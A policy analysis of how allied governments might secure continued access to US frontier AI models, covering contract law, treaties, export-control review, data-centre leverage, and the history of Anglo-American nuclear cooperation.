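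### When the government forbids the service

Suppose a provider spends 30 days training its next model on chips reserved for Poland. It has broken the contract and owes damages. The next month, the Commerce Department orders the provider to stop serving foreigners, and Polish users lose the same service for another 30 days. For this second outage, Poland would probably recover only what it had paid in advance.

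Contract law usually excuses a company when a government order makes performance illegal. Many contracts also have a "force majeure" clause, which lists government orders among the events that excuse both sides. American law on the sale of goods excuses a seller who obeys an order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid, and a court might well treat a service the same way. So a ruling that the June order was unlawful would not necessarily have given Anthropic's customers a claim against the company.

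The Supreme Court described the limits of this excuse in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). The event must contradict a basic assumption of the contract, and nothing in the contract's wording or circumstances may suggest that the party claiming the excuse should be liable anyway. A provider that signs a guarantee after June 2026 could hardly argue that nobody expected an American order, so its lawyers would want an express excuse in the contract.

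The choice of law may matter too. English courts generally excuse a party when performance is illegal in the country where it must take place, but not merely because the party's home country forbids it. In 1987 an English court ordered Bankers Trust, an American bank, to pay a Libyan bank more than $100 million held in London, although President Reagan had frozen Libyan assets at American banks' foreign branches. The freeze did not excuse Bankers Trust because it could pay in London without doing anything in New York.

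A US ban can still excuse a provider whose model runs in Warsaw under an English-law contract if the model needs a new key from California every day, because part of the performance then takes place in the United States. Even if the host sued and won, it would get only damages, and the provider would not risk criminal penalties to switch the model on.

A host should ask for a contract that excuses the provider from giving access only under a binding written order, and only for the models and users that the order names. A government request without an order, like the one that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, would then not be enough. The contract could also require the provider to apply at once for any licence that the order allows for the host's users.

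### Making the company bear the risk

The contract could go further and require the provider to pay the host if an American order interrupts the service, in effect insuring the host against such orders. Woodward and Rogoyski note that ordinary plans for supplier failure did not cover the June order, because the provider had not failed and could not fix the problem. The order would not have stopped Anthropic from sending money to an allied ministry. The clause would have to override the usual excuse for nonperformance and the standard limit on damages.

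Suppose the provider promises to make a single payment of $543 million if an order stops the service for more than 90 days. That amount is the estimated value of opening the site a year sooner. If the chance of such an order were 2% a year, the chance over fifteen years would be about 26%, and the expected payment would be about $142 million before discounting. The early opening would be worth more than the expected payment to the site's owner, which could share the gain with the provider. The 2% is an illustration, and there are too few cases to estimate the real figure.

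More seriously, one order could cut off every ally at once. A provider with ten such contracts would owe $5.4 billion just as it lost its foreign income. A host would therefore want a bank guarantee or money held by a third party, and the provider would charge for arranging it. In return, the host would gain a supplier with a strong financial reason to challenge an order or negotiate its end.

### What money and other remedies can do

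For users who spend $100 million a year, a refund for an 18-day interruption comes to about $5 million. That would not compensate a hospital that had to abandon a system mid-task, or a defender who missed a flaw. The host might not be able to buy an equivalent service, since the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were both restricted on the same day in June. Woodward and Rogoyski recount President Macron's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, and a refund does little to reduce that risk. Money is more useful after a long interruption, when it can pay for chips and staff to run an open-weight model.

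Some remedies work without a tribunal. The contract could suspend the host's minimum payments while the service is off, extend the guarantee by the length of the interruption, and raise the data centre's discounted electricity price to the market rate. If a hyperscaler owns the site, it must agree to the higher price, because it would be paying more when another company's service is interrupted.

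The host could also secure an option to buy the data centre at a price fixed in advance if the service stops for, say, six months. It would get the building, the grid connection and perhaps the chips, but not the frontier model. Washington could block the sale of advanced chips, since export controls cover their transfer within a foreign country as well as shipments to it. An option on only the building and grid connection would be safer. The host could let another company use them, or install chips that it already had permission to own.

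### Four forms of American promise

None of these contract terms binds the American government. For that, the ally needs a promise from Washington, which could take four forms.

| Form | How the United States makes it | How it can end | Effect of a later act of Congress | Whether an ally could sue on it in an American court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Officials sign it | Either side can abandon it at once | None needed; it is not law | No |
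| Executive agreement | The president concludes it alone | A president can withdraw, usually after any agreed notice | The act prevails | Very unlikely |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Both houses pass a law by majority vote | A president may withdraw, but the law stays until Congress repeals it | The act prevails | Only if the law allows it |
| Treaty | Two-thirds of voting senators consent and the president ratifies | Presidents have withdrawn without the Senate, usually after notice | The act prevails | Only if it has force in court and gives a right to sue |

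Most of the agreements signed since 2025 are political declarations. An executive agreement would at least bind the United States under international law. The president could not use one to override a statute, but export law gives the Commerce Department so much discretion that he could make substantial commitments about how the department would use it.

An unenforceable presidential commitment can offer little protection, as the June order shows. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the order imposed the kind of compulsory licensing that the president had ruled out ten days earlier.

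The Constitution puts treaties on the same footing as acts of Congress, as Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land* explains. A later act can therefore override a treaty inside the United States, though the country still breaks its international obligation. American courts also apply a treaty directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning that it takes effect as domestic law without a further statute. The American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* notes that courts have been reluctant to find treaties self-executing.

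*Medellín v. Texas* is the leading case. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him that he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that neither the international ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas, which executed Medellín that year. The United States had accepted an international duty, but the treaties did not make the International Court's judgments enforceable in American courts, and Congress had not passed a law to do so.

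An ally with an access treaty could likewise win an international ruling that no American judge would enforce against the Commerce Department. Congress could avoid this by passing a law to implement the treaty, which the Supreme Court said it could do even for treaties involving complex commercial disputes. The law would have to state that the ally or its users could sue.

Approval by Congress does not by itself make an agreement enforceable in American courts. *Out of Control*, a comment on American export controls in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, gives the example of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements. Congress approved them in a law that prevents foreign countries and companies from suing the federal government for breaking them.

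International courts could do little to enforce these deals. As *Out of Control* explains, the United States no longer accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so the court could hear a case against it only with its consent. A WTO panel could hear a complaint, but the loser can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that has no judges because Washington has blocked their appointment.

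Trade treaties also let governments restrict trade to protect their essential security. Panels can check whether a government invokes security in good faith, but seldom question its judgment of the danger. An access treaty would need a narrower exception and its own arbitration clause, with American consent given in advance. *Out of Control* suggests that a country with something extremely desirable to offer might obtain such consent, but identifies no case where a country has done so.

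### Whether Washington would pay for breaking its own promise

American law is more favourable when the government has signed a contract accepting the risk that the law will change. The *Winstar* case arose because the federal fund that insured savings banks could not afford to rescue the many that were failing. Regulators persuaded healthier banks and investors to take over the failing banks by promising that a buyer who paid more than a bank's identifiable assets were worth could count the difference towards the capital it had to hold. Congress prohibited this in 1989. Regulators then closed two of the three banks in the case for holding too little capital, and all three sued for damages.

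The government relied on the sovereign acts doctrine, which excuses it from paying as a contractor when a "public and general" law, one made for the whole country, prevents it from keeping its contract. It also argued that a promise to give up a sovereign power counts only if the contract states it in unmistakable terms.

Seven of the nine justices ruled for the banks but disagreed about why. Justice Souter, writing for four of them, reasoned that the regulators had promised to bear the cost if Congress changed the law, not to stop Congress from changing it, so paying damages left Congress free to legislate. In his view, even a public and general law would not have excused the government, because the contracts had dealt with that risk.

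A promise never to restrict Poland's access would therefore be weaker than a promise to pay a fixed sum for each day that an export control interrupted that access. The US government could also have trouble arguing that a private letter to one company was a public and general act. It would have a better argument if it issued a rule that covered every provider.

*Winstar* helps only those who have a contract with the American government. A Polish ministry that had contracted only with Anthropic could not rely on it. The American officials who signed such a contract would need authority to commit public money, which for a large sum would probably require an act of Congress. The contract should also be separate from any treaty, because the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most such cases, generally cannot hear claims that depend on one.

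No American administration is known to have offered an ally such a contract for AI. Even if one did, the ally could wait years for a remedy. The banks won their Supreme Court case seven years after Congress changed the law.

### How little courts review export controls

An ally or a provider might prefer to have the order itself overturned. Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice of many new rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. But Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly all export-control decisions from both the notice requirement and this court review.

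The remaining option is to claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard this claim is to win. In 2020 the Commerce Department accused Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, of using forced labour and put it on a list of foreign companies that generally may not receive American exports. Changji argued that the part of the law creating the list mentioned weapons, terrorism and similar threats, but not human rights.

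The appeals court refused to suspend the listing. Changji had to show that the department had plainly violated a "clear and mandatory" limit set by Congress, not just that it had misread the law. The judges repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt with little chance of success. The same law also allows "any other action" needed to carry it out, and the judges said they owe the government extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

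FedEx lost a similar case after objecting that the department could punish it for unknowingly carrying restricted goods. *Contrary to National Security*, an article in a Columbia University law journal, suggests that the company might have done better under the ordinary test for arbitrary decisions.

These rulings weaken the objection that the June order misused the regulations' section on military intelligence. In *Changji*, the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an *ultra vires* claim. A critic would have a stronger argument that Commerce skipped a step that Congress requires, such as the consultation that four members of Congress asked about.

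No judge has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued the United States in June, claiming a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Short orders are hard to test in court because the dispute can end before a judge rules.

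A provider could also defy an order and then challenge the penalty, since courts can review civil penalties for export violations. But few executives would try this, because wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Courts examine some other national-security decisions more closely. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) partly reversed a ruling against DJI, a drone maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company, and sent the case back. The same month a California judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by declaring it a supply-chain risk, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

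In September, however, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude on national-security grounds, Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. These rulings came about six months after the Pentagon's decision, so even fuller review would have been too slow for an 18-day order.

Donohue (2026) finds that courts have become less willing to defer to the government on national security matters. Congress could help by ending the exemption for export controls. In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, recommended this for an earlier export law. The government might then claim the foreign affairs exemption instead. Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a notice in March 2025 that treats trade as part of foreign affairs, but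 lawyers told Export Compliance Daily that judges would decide for themselves whether it is (*Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review*, 2025).

### Terms that might survive these limits

An ally is unlikely to persuade the US government to give up the power to stop a dangerous model, but might persuade it to use that power more slowly and predictably.

The most useful term would be a standing licence exception in the Commerce Department's regulations. Once a provider had released a model to private American customers, named allies would need no licence to use it, receive its weights at an approved site, or get updates. The UAE already has a permission of this kind for chips. The exception should also say that it cannot be suspended outside an emergency by an is-informed letter, which the department can send to a company to impose a licence requirement.

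With published criteria, allies would know what makes a model dangerous enough to restrict. The criteria might require evidence that the model gives attackers an ability they could not get from other available models. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for restricting frontier models, and Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, also looks to Congress to define the power.

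Before restricting a model, the Commerce Department could give allies 14 days' notice and show their testing institutes the evidence. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, so joint testing is practical. In an emergency, the department could restrict a model first, but the order would cover only the model it named, give a written reason, and expire after 14 days unless the commerce secretary renewed it. The emergency exception might also let hospitals and approved cyber-defenders keep using the model.

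How long these terms would last depends on who grants them:

| Term | If the president or Commerce Department grants it | If Congress puts it in a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Licence exception for named allies | Commerce can withdraw it by a new rule, possibly within days | Only Congress can repeal it, which usually takes months or longer |
| Published criteria | Commerce can rewrite them without public comment | Commerce cannot change them, though it decides how they apply |
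| Notice and consultation | The president can drop the commitment the same day | Congress must repeal the duty; officials who ignored it would risk a lawsuit |
| Narrow emergency exception | The president or Commerce can widen it the same day | Officials can use it at once, but only Congress can widen it |

The president must already tell two congressional committees in advance about proposed changes to the export regulations, which gives an ally some chance to find out and object. A letter to one company does not change the regulations, so it probably requires no advance notice.

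A statute would give an ally the most protection, particularly if it let the ally's users sue and required courts to decide quickly. It would make notice the clear and mandatory duty that the judges in *Changji* were looking for. It would also need to cover the laws on sanctions and defence priority orders, or the president could use them to interrupt the service.

Under these terms, Lutnick could still have stopped Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June. By 26 June he would have had to renew the order with a written reason or let foreign users return, five days before they actually did.

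## Enforcement by putting the company's investment at risk

A host government that doesn't want to wait for a court or for Congress can cut off the data centre's electricity. Leicht relies on this threat in *Cut Off*. His argument has four steps:

1. An American company signs the deal and spends billions of dollars on a data centre in the host country.
2. If the company breaks its promise, the host cuts the power. The data centre becomes stranded capital, an investment that loses its value because the owner can no longer use it where it stands.
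3. The company foresees this and keeps its promise, even when chips are short and other customers would pay more.
4. If Washington considers restricting access, the company lobbies against the restriction to protect its investment.

Threatening the company's investment can discourage it from choosing to take chips away from the host's users. If the decision is Washington's, the threat can help prevent an order only to the extent that the company can successfully lobby against it.

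### Hostages and sunk money

Rulers once exchanged hostages to guarantee treaties. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) applied the idea to business. A company that makes an irreversible investment in a relationship has in effect given its partner a hostage. It loses the investment if the relationship breaks down, so the partner has reason to believe its promises. Williamson distinguished these commitments, which both sides make to protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage.

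An investment works best as a hostage when it is worth a lot to the company and little to the host country. Otherwise the host may be tempted to find a pretext to seize it. Encrypting the model weights helps, because a host that seized the building would not get a frontier model. It would still get chips worth billions of dollars, so the company has some reason to worry.

In 1971, the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" for a deal whose terms go out of date once the investor has spent its money. Before a mining company builds, it can choose among several countries and demand generous terms. Once it has dug the mine, it can't move it, and the government can raise taxes or demand a share. *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem* (Shotts, 2015) reduces the problem to two moves: a firm decides whether to invest, and then the government decides whether to expropriate.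 A firm that expects expropriation won't invest, so a government can lose investment because it has the power to expropriate.

In a compute-for-access deal, the host country would enforce the promise of access through its power over the money the company has already invested there. But the host would also become more vulnerable over time as its hospitals and ministries came to depend on the model, whereas a government with a copper mine rarely needs the copper every day.

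### The company's decision and the government's decision

Suppose a provider owns the data centre and is tempted to train its next model on chips reserved for the host. It has a financial reason to keep its promise if

*p* × *L* > *G*

Here *G* is what the provider would gain by diverting the chips, *L* is what it would lose without electricity, and *p* is the chance that the host would cut the power.

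In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it opens, so a reserved tenth of its capacity earns nearly $20 million. If those chips are worth twice as much to the provider for training, diverting them gains it about $20 million a month, while a power cut would cost it about $200 million a month. If the cut lasts as long as the diversion, the provider should keep its promise whenever it puts the chance of a cut above one in ten. That threshold is low, so the threat could work well against this kind of breach. It might fail if the provider thought finishing its next model sooner would put it far ahead of its rivals, because the gain from diversion, *G*, would then be much larger.

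If a hyperscaler owns the site, the provider gains from the diversion but the hyperscaler loses from the power cut. The hyperscaler could protect itself with a lease that requires the provider to keep paying rent if the provider's own breach causes the cut. At the price Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, the provider would owe about $136 million a month for 100 megawatts of chips it couldn't use.

Now suppose the American government is considering an order against foreign users. It has reason to hold back if

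*w* × *T* + *A* > *S*

*S* is the security benefit that officials expect from the order. *T* is the total that American companies would lose if the host countries cut the power, and *w* is the weight officials give to those losses. *A* stands for other drawbacks, such as the anger of allies. Every new foreign data centre increases *T*, but this makes no difference if *w* is close to zero.

Once the US government has issued the order, the company will obey it. By obeying, it would lose at most its foreign investment, whereas its executives could go to prison if it refused. A chief executive is unlikely to risk prison to save a data centre in Poland, even one worth ten times as much. The host can punish the company for obeying, but that won't restore the service. The investment therefore helps the host against an American order only if the risk to it leads the US government not to issue the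 order, to exempt the host, or to lift the order sooner.

### Whether Washington would listen

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht described how the lobbying might work. Nvidia and Anthropic, ideally joined by developers with better political connections, would tell officials that they had contracts and gigawatts of computing in allied countries, and would ask for an exception for those countries. Leicht thinks narrow exceptions for allies are fairly easy to get, as long as someone in the discussions has a reason to ask.

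He expects this to work mainly when Washington lets American firms buy a model freely but wants to keep it from foreigners. Officials who thought the model extremely dangerous would be unlikely to let the whole American market use it. *S* in the inequality is therefore small, so even a modest loss to American business might change the decision.

Leicht therefore calls the June order a "red herring". Fable 5 was unavailable to Americans too, so foreign users were no worse off than American ones. But the order itself covered only foreigners, and Anthropic may be able to separate them from Americans next time.

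The June order is discouraging evidence about *w*. The loss of Anthropic's sales did not deter officials, even when it spread to American customers. Less than a day passed between Amazon's first call and Lutnick's letter, which left little time for lobbying. Amazon, which might well own a foreign data centre for Anthropic, itself raised the alarm. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the June order overrode American developers' commercial reason not to cut off foreign users, from whom they earn more and more.

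Leicht became more pessimistic after the order. In *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), he writes that officials never seriously considered the effect on allies, and concludes that "no interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds this sort of administration". He still regards access deals as the best available option, but no longer thinks they would work in every scenario.

Lobbying is more likely to work once the first emergency has passed. Two weeks after the order, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, all of them American. A company with data centres in Poland and South Korea would have had a reason to ask for Polish and Korean users to be added. If it had succeeded, those users might have regained access days or weeks sooner, a much smaller benefit than protection against the order itself.

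For restricted models such as Mythos, Leicht expects security cooperation to matter more than data centres. The interviewer, Tom Reed, mentioned a *Wired* report that the June order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials alleged had ties to China. More American chips in South Korea would not have addressed that concern. Leicht thinks firms that want such models will have to meet American standards on cybersecurity and ties to China.

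### What a company would lose on 100 megawatts

Woodward and Rogoyski cite a consultancy's estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, so a 100-megawatt site would cost about $4 billion. Computing equipment accounts for about 80% of the capital, according to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At that share, the equipment would cost about $3.2 billion, and the building, cooling and electrical systems about $0.8 billion. The company can move the equipment but has to replace it every three to six years.

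The table compares a permanent power cut at the start of the first year with one at the start of the fourth. It assumes that the computing equipment loses its value evenly over four years and everything else over twelve. It also assumes that monthly income falls from $200 million to $60 million as the chips age, and that moving the equipment takes six months.

| | Start of year one | Start of year four |
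|---|---|---|
| Value of computing equipment | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Value of building, cooling and electrical systems | $0.8 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Loss if nothing can leave the site | $4.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Income lost during a six-month move | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Loss if the computing equipment can leave | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

If the company can take its equipment away, it loses about half as much in year four as in year one. These figures exclude transport costs and any profits the company might have made after the first twelve years.

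Six months is realistic only if the company already has another building with spare power. If it had to build one, even in the United States, it would typically wait two years, and the chips would lose half their working life in storage. The shortage of power that draws a company to the host country also makes it harder to leave. A host could increase the loss by stopping the chips at the border, but that would be seizure, and other investors would notice.

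The company's stake rises each time it buys new chips and is smallest just before the next delivery, so a company that planned to break its promise would do so then. A contract could keep the stake steadier by requiring the company to replace a quarter of the chips each year. On the same assumptions, the equipment would then always be worth between $1.2 billion and $2 billion.

The mining company in Vernon's example sinks most of its money once, whereas the owner of a data centre has to decide every few years whether to invest again. If the host abuses its power, the owner can stop investing, and the host will be left with an old building and outdated chips.

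A host that pays for the building itself has less leverage over the company. In Abu Dhabi, G42's subsidiary Khazna built the first data centres on the UAE–US campus. Cutting off their electricity would leave an Emirati investment idle, while American companies could remove any equipment they owned. Investing its own money may still win a Gulf state better terms at the start.

A $2 billion loss would also be small for the industry, at 0.3% of the roughly $650 billion that American hyperscalers were expected to invest in AI in 2026. One such site would give a company a reason to honour its contract with the host, but hardly a reason to use its political influence to fight the White House. A gigawatt of capacity would put ten times as much at stake.

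### Whether the host would cut the power

One economist, in reading notes on Williamson, objects that a hostage guarantees nothing unless its holder would find it worthwhile to carry out the threat. A company deciding whether to break its promise would also consider whether the holder would do so.

A host that cut the power would lose tax revenue, jobs and about $66 million a year in electricity sales at American prices. Its users would also lose whatever the site still supplied. In June, Anthropic's older models kept running while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were off, so a host that responded by cutting the power could have lost the older models too. The threat is even less credible after a smaller breach. If a provider still supplied half the reserved capacity, a complete power cut would make the host lose that half as well.

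After a total cut-off, the host would have little left to lose by carrying out its threat. But a total cut-off would most likely come from an American order, which would prevent the company from restoring the service however much it was losing.

A smaller response would be more believable. The host could first reduce the site's electricity by a tenth, then by a fifth, and restore it when the provider complied. If the contract made these steps automatic, no minister would have to order them under American pressure. The host would need the legal right to reduce the supply, because in most countries a minister can't simply tell a grid operator to disconnect a customer. If the site had its own gas turbines, the host would have to restrict the gas supply too.

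A shortage of grid connections makes the threat more credible, because the host could give the freed connection to someone else. In Britain, where the queue for connections is long, another company would probably want it at once, although it would ask what had happened to the previous company.

American retaliation is the greatest danger for the host. Leicht mentions tariffs on unrelated goods, an end to intelligence cooperation, and pressure on European security, including over Ukraine. He says no AI policy can solve this problem, because the host needs more power in its wider relationship with the United States. Poland relies on American troops for its defence, so it would risk far more than the value of a data centre. Washington would have less reason to defend a company that had broken its contract for commercial gain, though it might do so anyway.

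### What the host could still use

The threat is more credible if the host can manage without the company for a while by using open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. An office that summarises documents would hardly notice a three-month lag, but teams looking for software flaws would lose more.

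The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* similarly describes Chinese models as an alternative supply that American export controls cannot restrict. These models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

The host would also need chips to run an open-weight model, and it would have just cut the power to the largest group of them in the country. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could build enough capacity for its government and critical infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is much less than the cost of a $4 billion data centre, but this capacity would not serve the whole economy.

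They also advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a website or cloud service can stop offering a model. In July 2026, reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models led companies including Microsoft and Nvidia to defend open weights publicly. China could also stop publishing its best models. Neither government could easily disable a copy already stored on a ministry's own machines. But a host that used Chinese models in sensitive offices might find it harder to meet American security conditions later.

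A second American provider is the best fallback if the first breaks its contract for commercial reasons. Its models may be just as good, and it would want the customer's business. It offers much less protection against the US government, which can hold back both providers' newest models at the same time, as it did in June.

Leicht has become more doubtful about the joint European fallback he proposed in *Import Imperatives*. In *The Moonshot* he is sceptical of "fast followers", companies such as Mistral that try to stay a few months behind the frontier. These companies learn partly by observing and copying the leading models, so they would fall further behind if Washington hid those models. They would also lack the leaders' best coding agents, which speed up research. Leicht argues that if the leading models remained available, a country would do better to import them.

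That is a good argument against relying on a fast follower permanently. But in a dispute lasting a few months, the fallback only has to keep essential services running, which a European model that trails the frontier might do. The earlier proposal is more useful here.

An allied frontier model would remove the dependence, but it couldn't help in a dispute that had already begun. Leicht thinks a project to build one might succeed within two years if all went well. He roughly estimates that it would cost $500 billion over four years, including about three million advanced Nvidia chips. Because Nvidia is an American company, Washington could stop the project much as it stopped Fable 5.

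### Joint action and stronger threats

Several hosts could agree to cut the power together if any of them lost access. Ten sites of 100 megawatts would put about $40 billion of American investment at risk, and Washington would have to retaliate against the whole group. But each member would gain by staying out, because a company leaving Poland, for example, would need another site, and Germany might offer one.

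Leicht expects the same problem with any allied coalition. The United States could offer Britain, for example, large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls if it left the group. He suggests that members commit, in advance, money and infrastructure that they can't take back. A group of hosts could ask each member for a deposit, which the member would lose if it kept the power on.

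Allies could also withhold the parts and machines that American AI needs. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to *The Moonshot* by the policy writer guywj, proposes that middle powers pool their strengths and bargain for access together. The Netherlands would contribute chipmaking machines, South Korea memory chips, Japan semiconductor equipment, and Canada and Norway energy.

So far, single countries have gained little from such strengths. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, yet guywj finds that this gave Europe almost no influence in negotiations over export controls. ASML's position instead attracted more American pressure, because the United States could respond through security, finance or trade. A coalition might withstand that pressure better. Its members would risk much less than $500 billion, and if the coalition held, they could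 later use it to build a model of their own.

*The Moonshot* describes a version of this threat, which Leicht calls a "coercion shield", meant to protect an allied AI project's supply of chips. If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, the allies would restrict the machines, materials and memory that American AI depends on. The threat would also put pressure on Nvidia, which needs those supplies to stay in business and has more influence with the administration than Anthropic does. The allies would ask only that Nvidia be allowed to keep selling to them, which would be easier to win than getting Washington to lift a security order on a model it considers dangerous.

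A threat to the chip supply is stronger than a threat to one data centre because it would affect the whole American industry, including military suppliers. But it would also hurt the allies, since South Korean memory makers would lose sales and fewer chips would reach the allies' own data centres. Delaying new chipmaking machines might not reduce chip production for months, while the host needs its models back within days. Threatening to supply China instead would give Washington a new security reason to withhold American models.

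These are threats in Williamson's sense, because the American side would not have accepted them in exchange for anything. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that coercion encourages the other side to look for a way out, and that repeated coercion makes the search more urgent. They are discussing American control of AI models, but withholding chipmaking equipment could likewise give the United States a stronger reason to make the equipment itself.

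The most extreme proposal would let allies disable American data centres. Allies could hold an off switch for data centres inside the United States, or American companies could put data centres where allies could easily attack them, such as in orbit. The US government would accept this in return for the allies' chips, as a guarantee of continued access. The proposal is meant for a later period, when advanced AI might make the United States too strong for any other pressure to work.

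The risks seem far greater than the benefits. Hackers or a hostile state might gain control of the switches, and a false alarm could shut down American hospitals and banks. Washington would probably treat deliberate use of the switches as an attack, possibly as an act of war. It would also have an incentive to remove them secretly before cutting off its allies. Even if the switches worked as planned, using them would destroy the machines that run the models the allies want. An American government seems very unlikely to agree to this.

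### How the threat raises the price

Investors will want compensation for the risk that the host cuts the power, and the amount can be roughly estimated from the table. If the company can remove its equipment, a permanent power cut would lose it about $1.5 billion, averaged over the life of the chips. If it puts the chance of such a cut at 2% a year, its expected loss is $30 million a year. Over twelve years, discounted at 6%, that is worth about $250 million today.

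That is nearly half of the $543 million the company gains by opening a year early. At a 5% annual chance, the expected loss is about $630 million, which is more than that gain. For comparison, at the rates the Carnegie researchers assume, war insurance in the Gulf would cost $20–40 million a year for a $4 billion site. A friendly government with a broad right to cut the power could cost an investor about as much as the danger of Iranian missiles in that model.

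This would affect companies that build with borrowed money most, because their lenders would also charge more. A company might also protect itself by building a smaller site or sending older chips, which would leave the host with less computing power and less investment to threaten.

American government insurance against expropriation could weaken the threat too, though it might not cover a power cut that the contract allows. If it did, the company would have less reason to keep its promise, because an American government agency would bear the loss. That would at least give Washington a direct stake in the data centre.

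The host can lower the price by limiting its own enforcement powers. It could promise to act only after an arbitrator finds a breach, to reduce the electricity supply in steps, and to let the company remove its equipment. The provider would still have good reason not to divert reserved chips, since in the earlier example a slightly more than one-in-ten chance of enforcement is enough to deter it.

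Giving the host a right to cut the power after an American order would be much more expensive for what it achieves. The company can't prevent the order and would charge for the risk, and the host would gain only a company that lobbies harder in Washington. That may be worth paying for if the company is Nvidia, but it would probably have been a waste of money with Anthropic in June 2026.

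## How earlier promises of access to strategic goods held up

No ally has yet received a firm guarantee of access to AI, but governments have promised one another nuclear technology, reactor fuel and priority in weapons orders, and a company has promised vaccines to the European Union. Several of the partners had already given something valuable by the time they needed the promise kept. A host country would be in the same position once its data centre was running.

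### Britain's share of the atomic bomb

In September 1941 Britain became the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The minister in charge warned Churchill that Britain's research was "a dwindling asset".

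In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which brought British scientists into the American atomic bomb project. The agreement provided for full exchange of research information but left exchange about large plants to case-by-case arrangements (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). Neither country would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. Britain gave up any postwar commercial benefit beyond what the American president considered fair. The agreement was meant to finish the bomb during the war, and it didn't provide for sharing information afterwards.

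Churchill tried to close this gap in 1944, when he and Roosevelt agreed at Hyde Park that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries ended it. Brown reports that Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the agreement. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". The British thought the memorandum included help with plutonium plants, but Truman replied that it covered only basic science, according to an internal history by a State Department official (Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*).

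Congress settled the argument in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act (reproduced in Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946). The act banned exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Passing secret data to help a foreign country could bring 20 years in prison. Only later treaties approved by the Senate or agreements approved by Congress could override the act, so it did not protect the wartime promises. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), so legislators could hardly have made an exception for it.

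Britain still had uranium. From July 1946 the two countries divided new ore equally, and Britain's share piled up while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 Britain agreed to let the United States have most of the ore and to replace the Quebec Agreement, giving up its right to be consulted before the bomb was used. In return, the Americans agreed to share information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. Arneson admits that they shared less than Britain wanted.

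Britain had traded its best leverage for a promise limited by the same law that had cut it off. When it asked for full collaboration the following year, the United States already had the uranium. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme, was exposed as a Soviet spy, which ended any remaining chance of a joint project.

Britain regained access after it had built its own bomb. The government secretly started a weapons programme in January 1947 and tested a bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellites in 1957 made the United States feel vulnerable, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan took the opportunity to propose pooling the two countries' efforts. Congress changed the law, and the governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. This time Congress was involved from the start. When the governments expanded the agreement in 1959, the new text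 had to lie before Congress for sixty days, as Macmillan explained in Hansard's *Atomic Energy (Anglo-American Agreement)* (1959).

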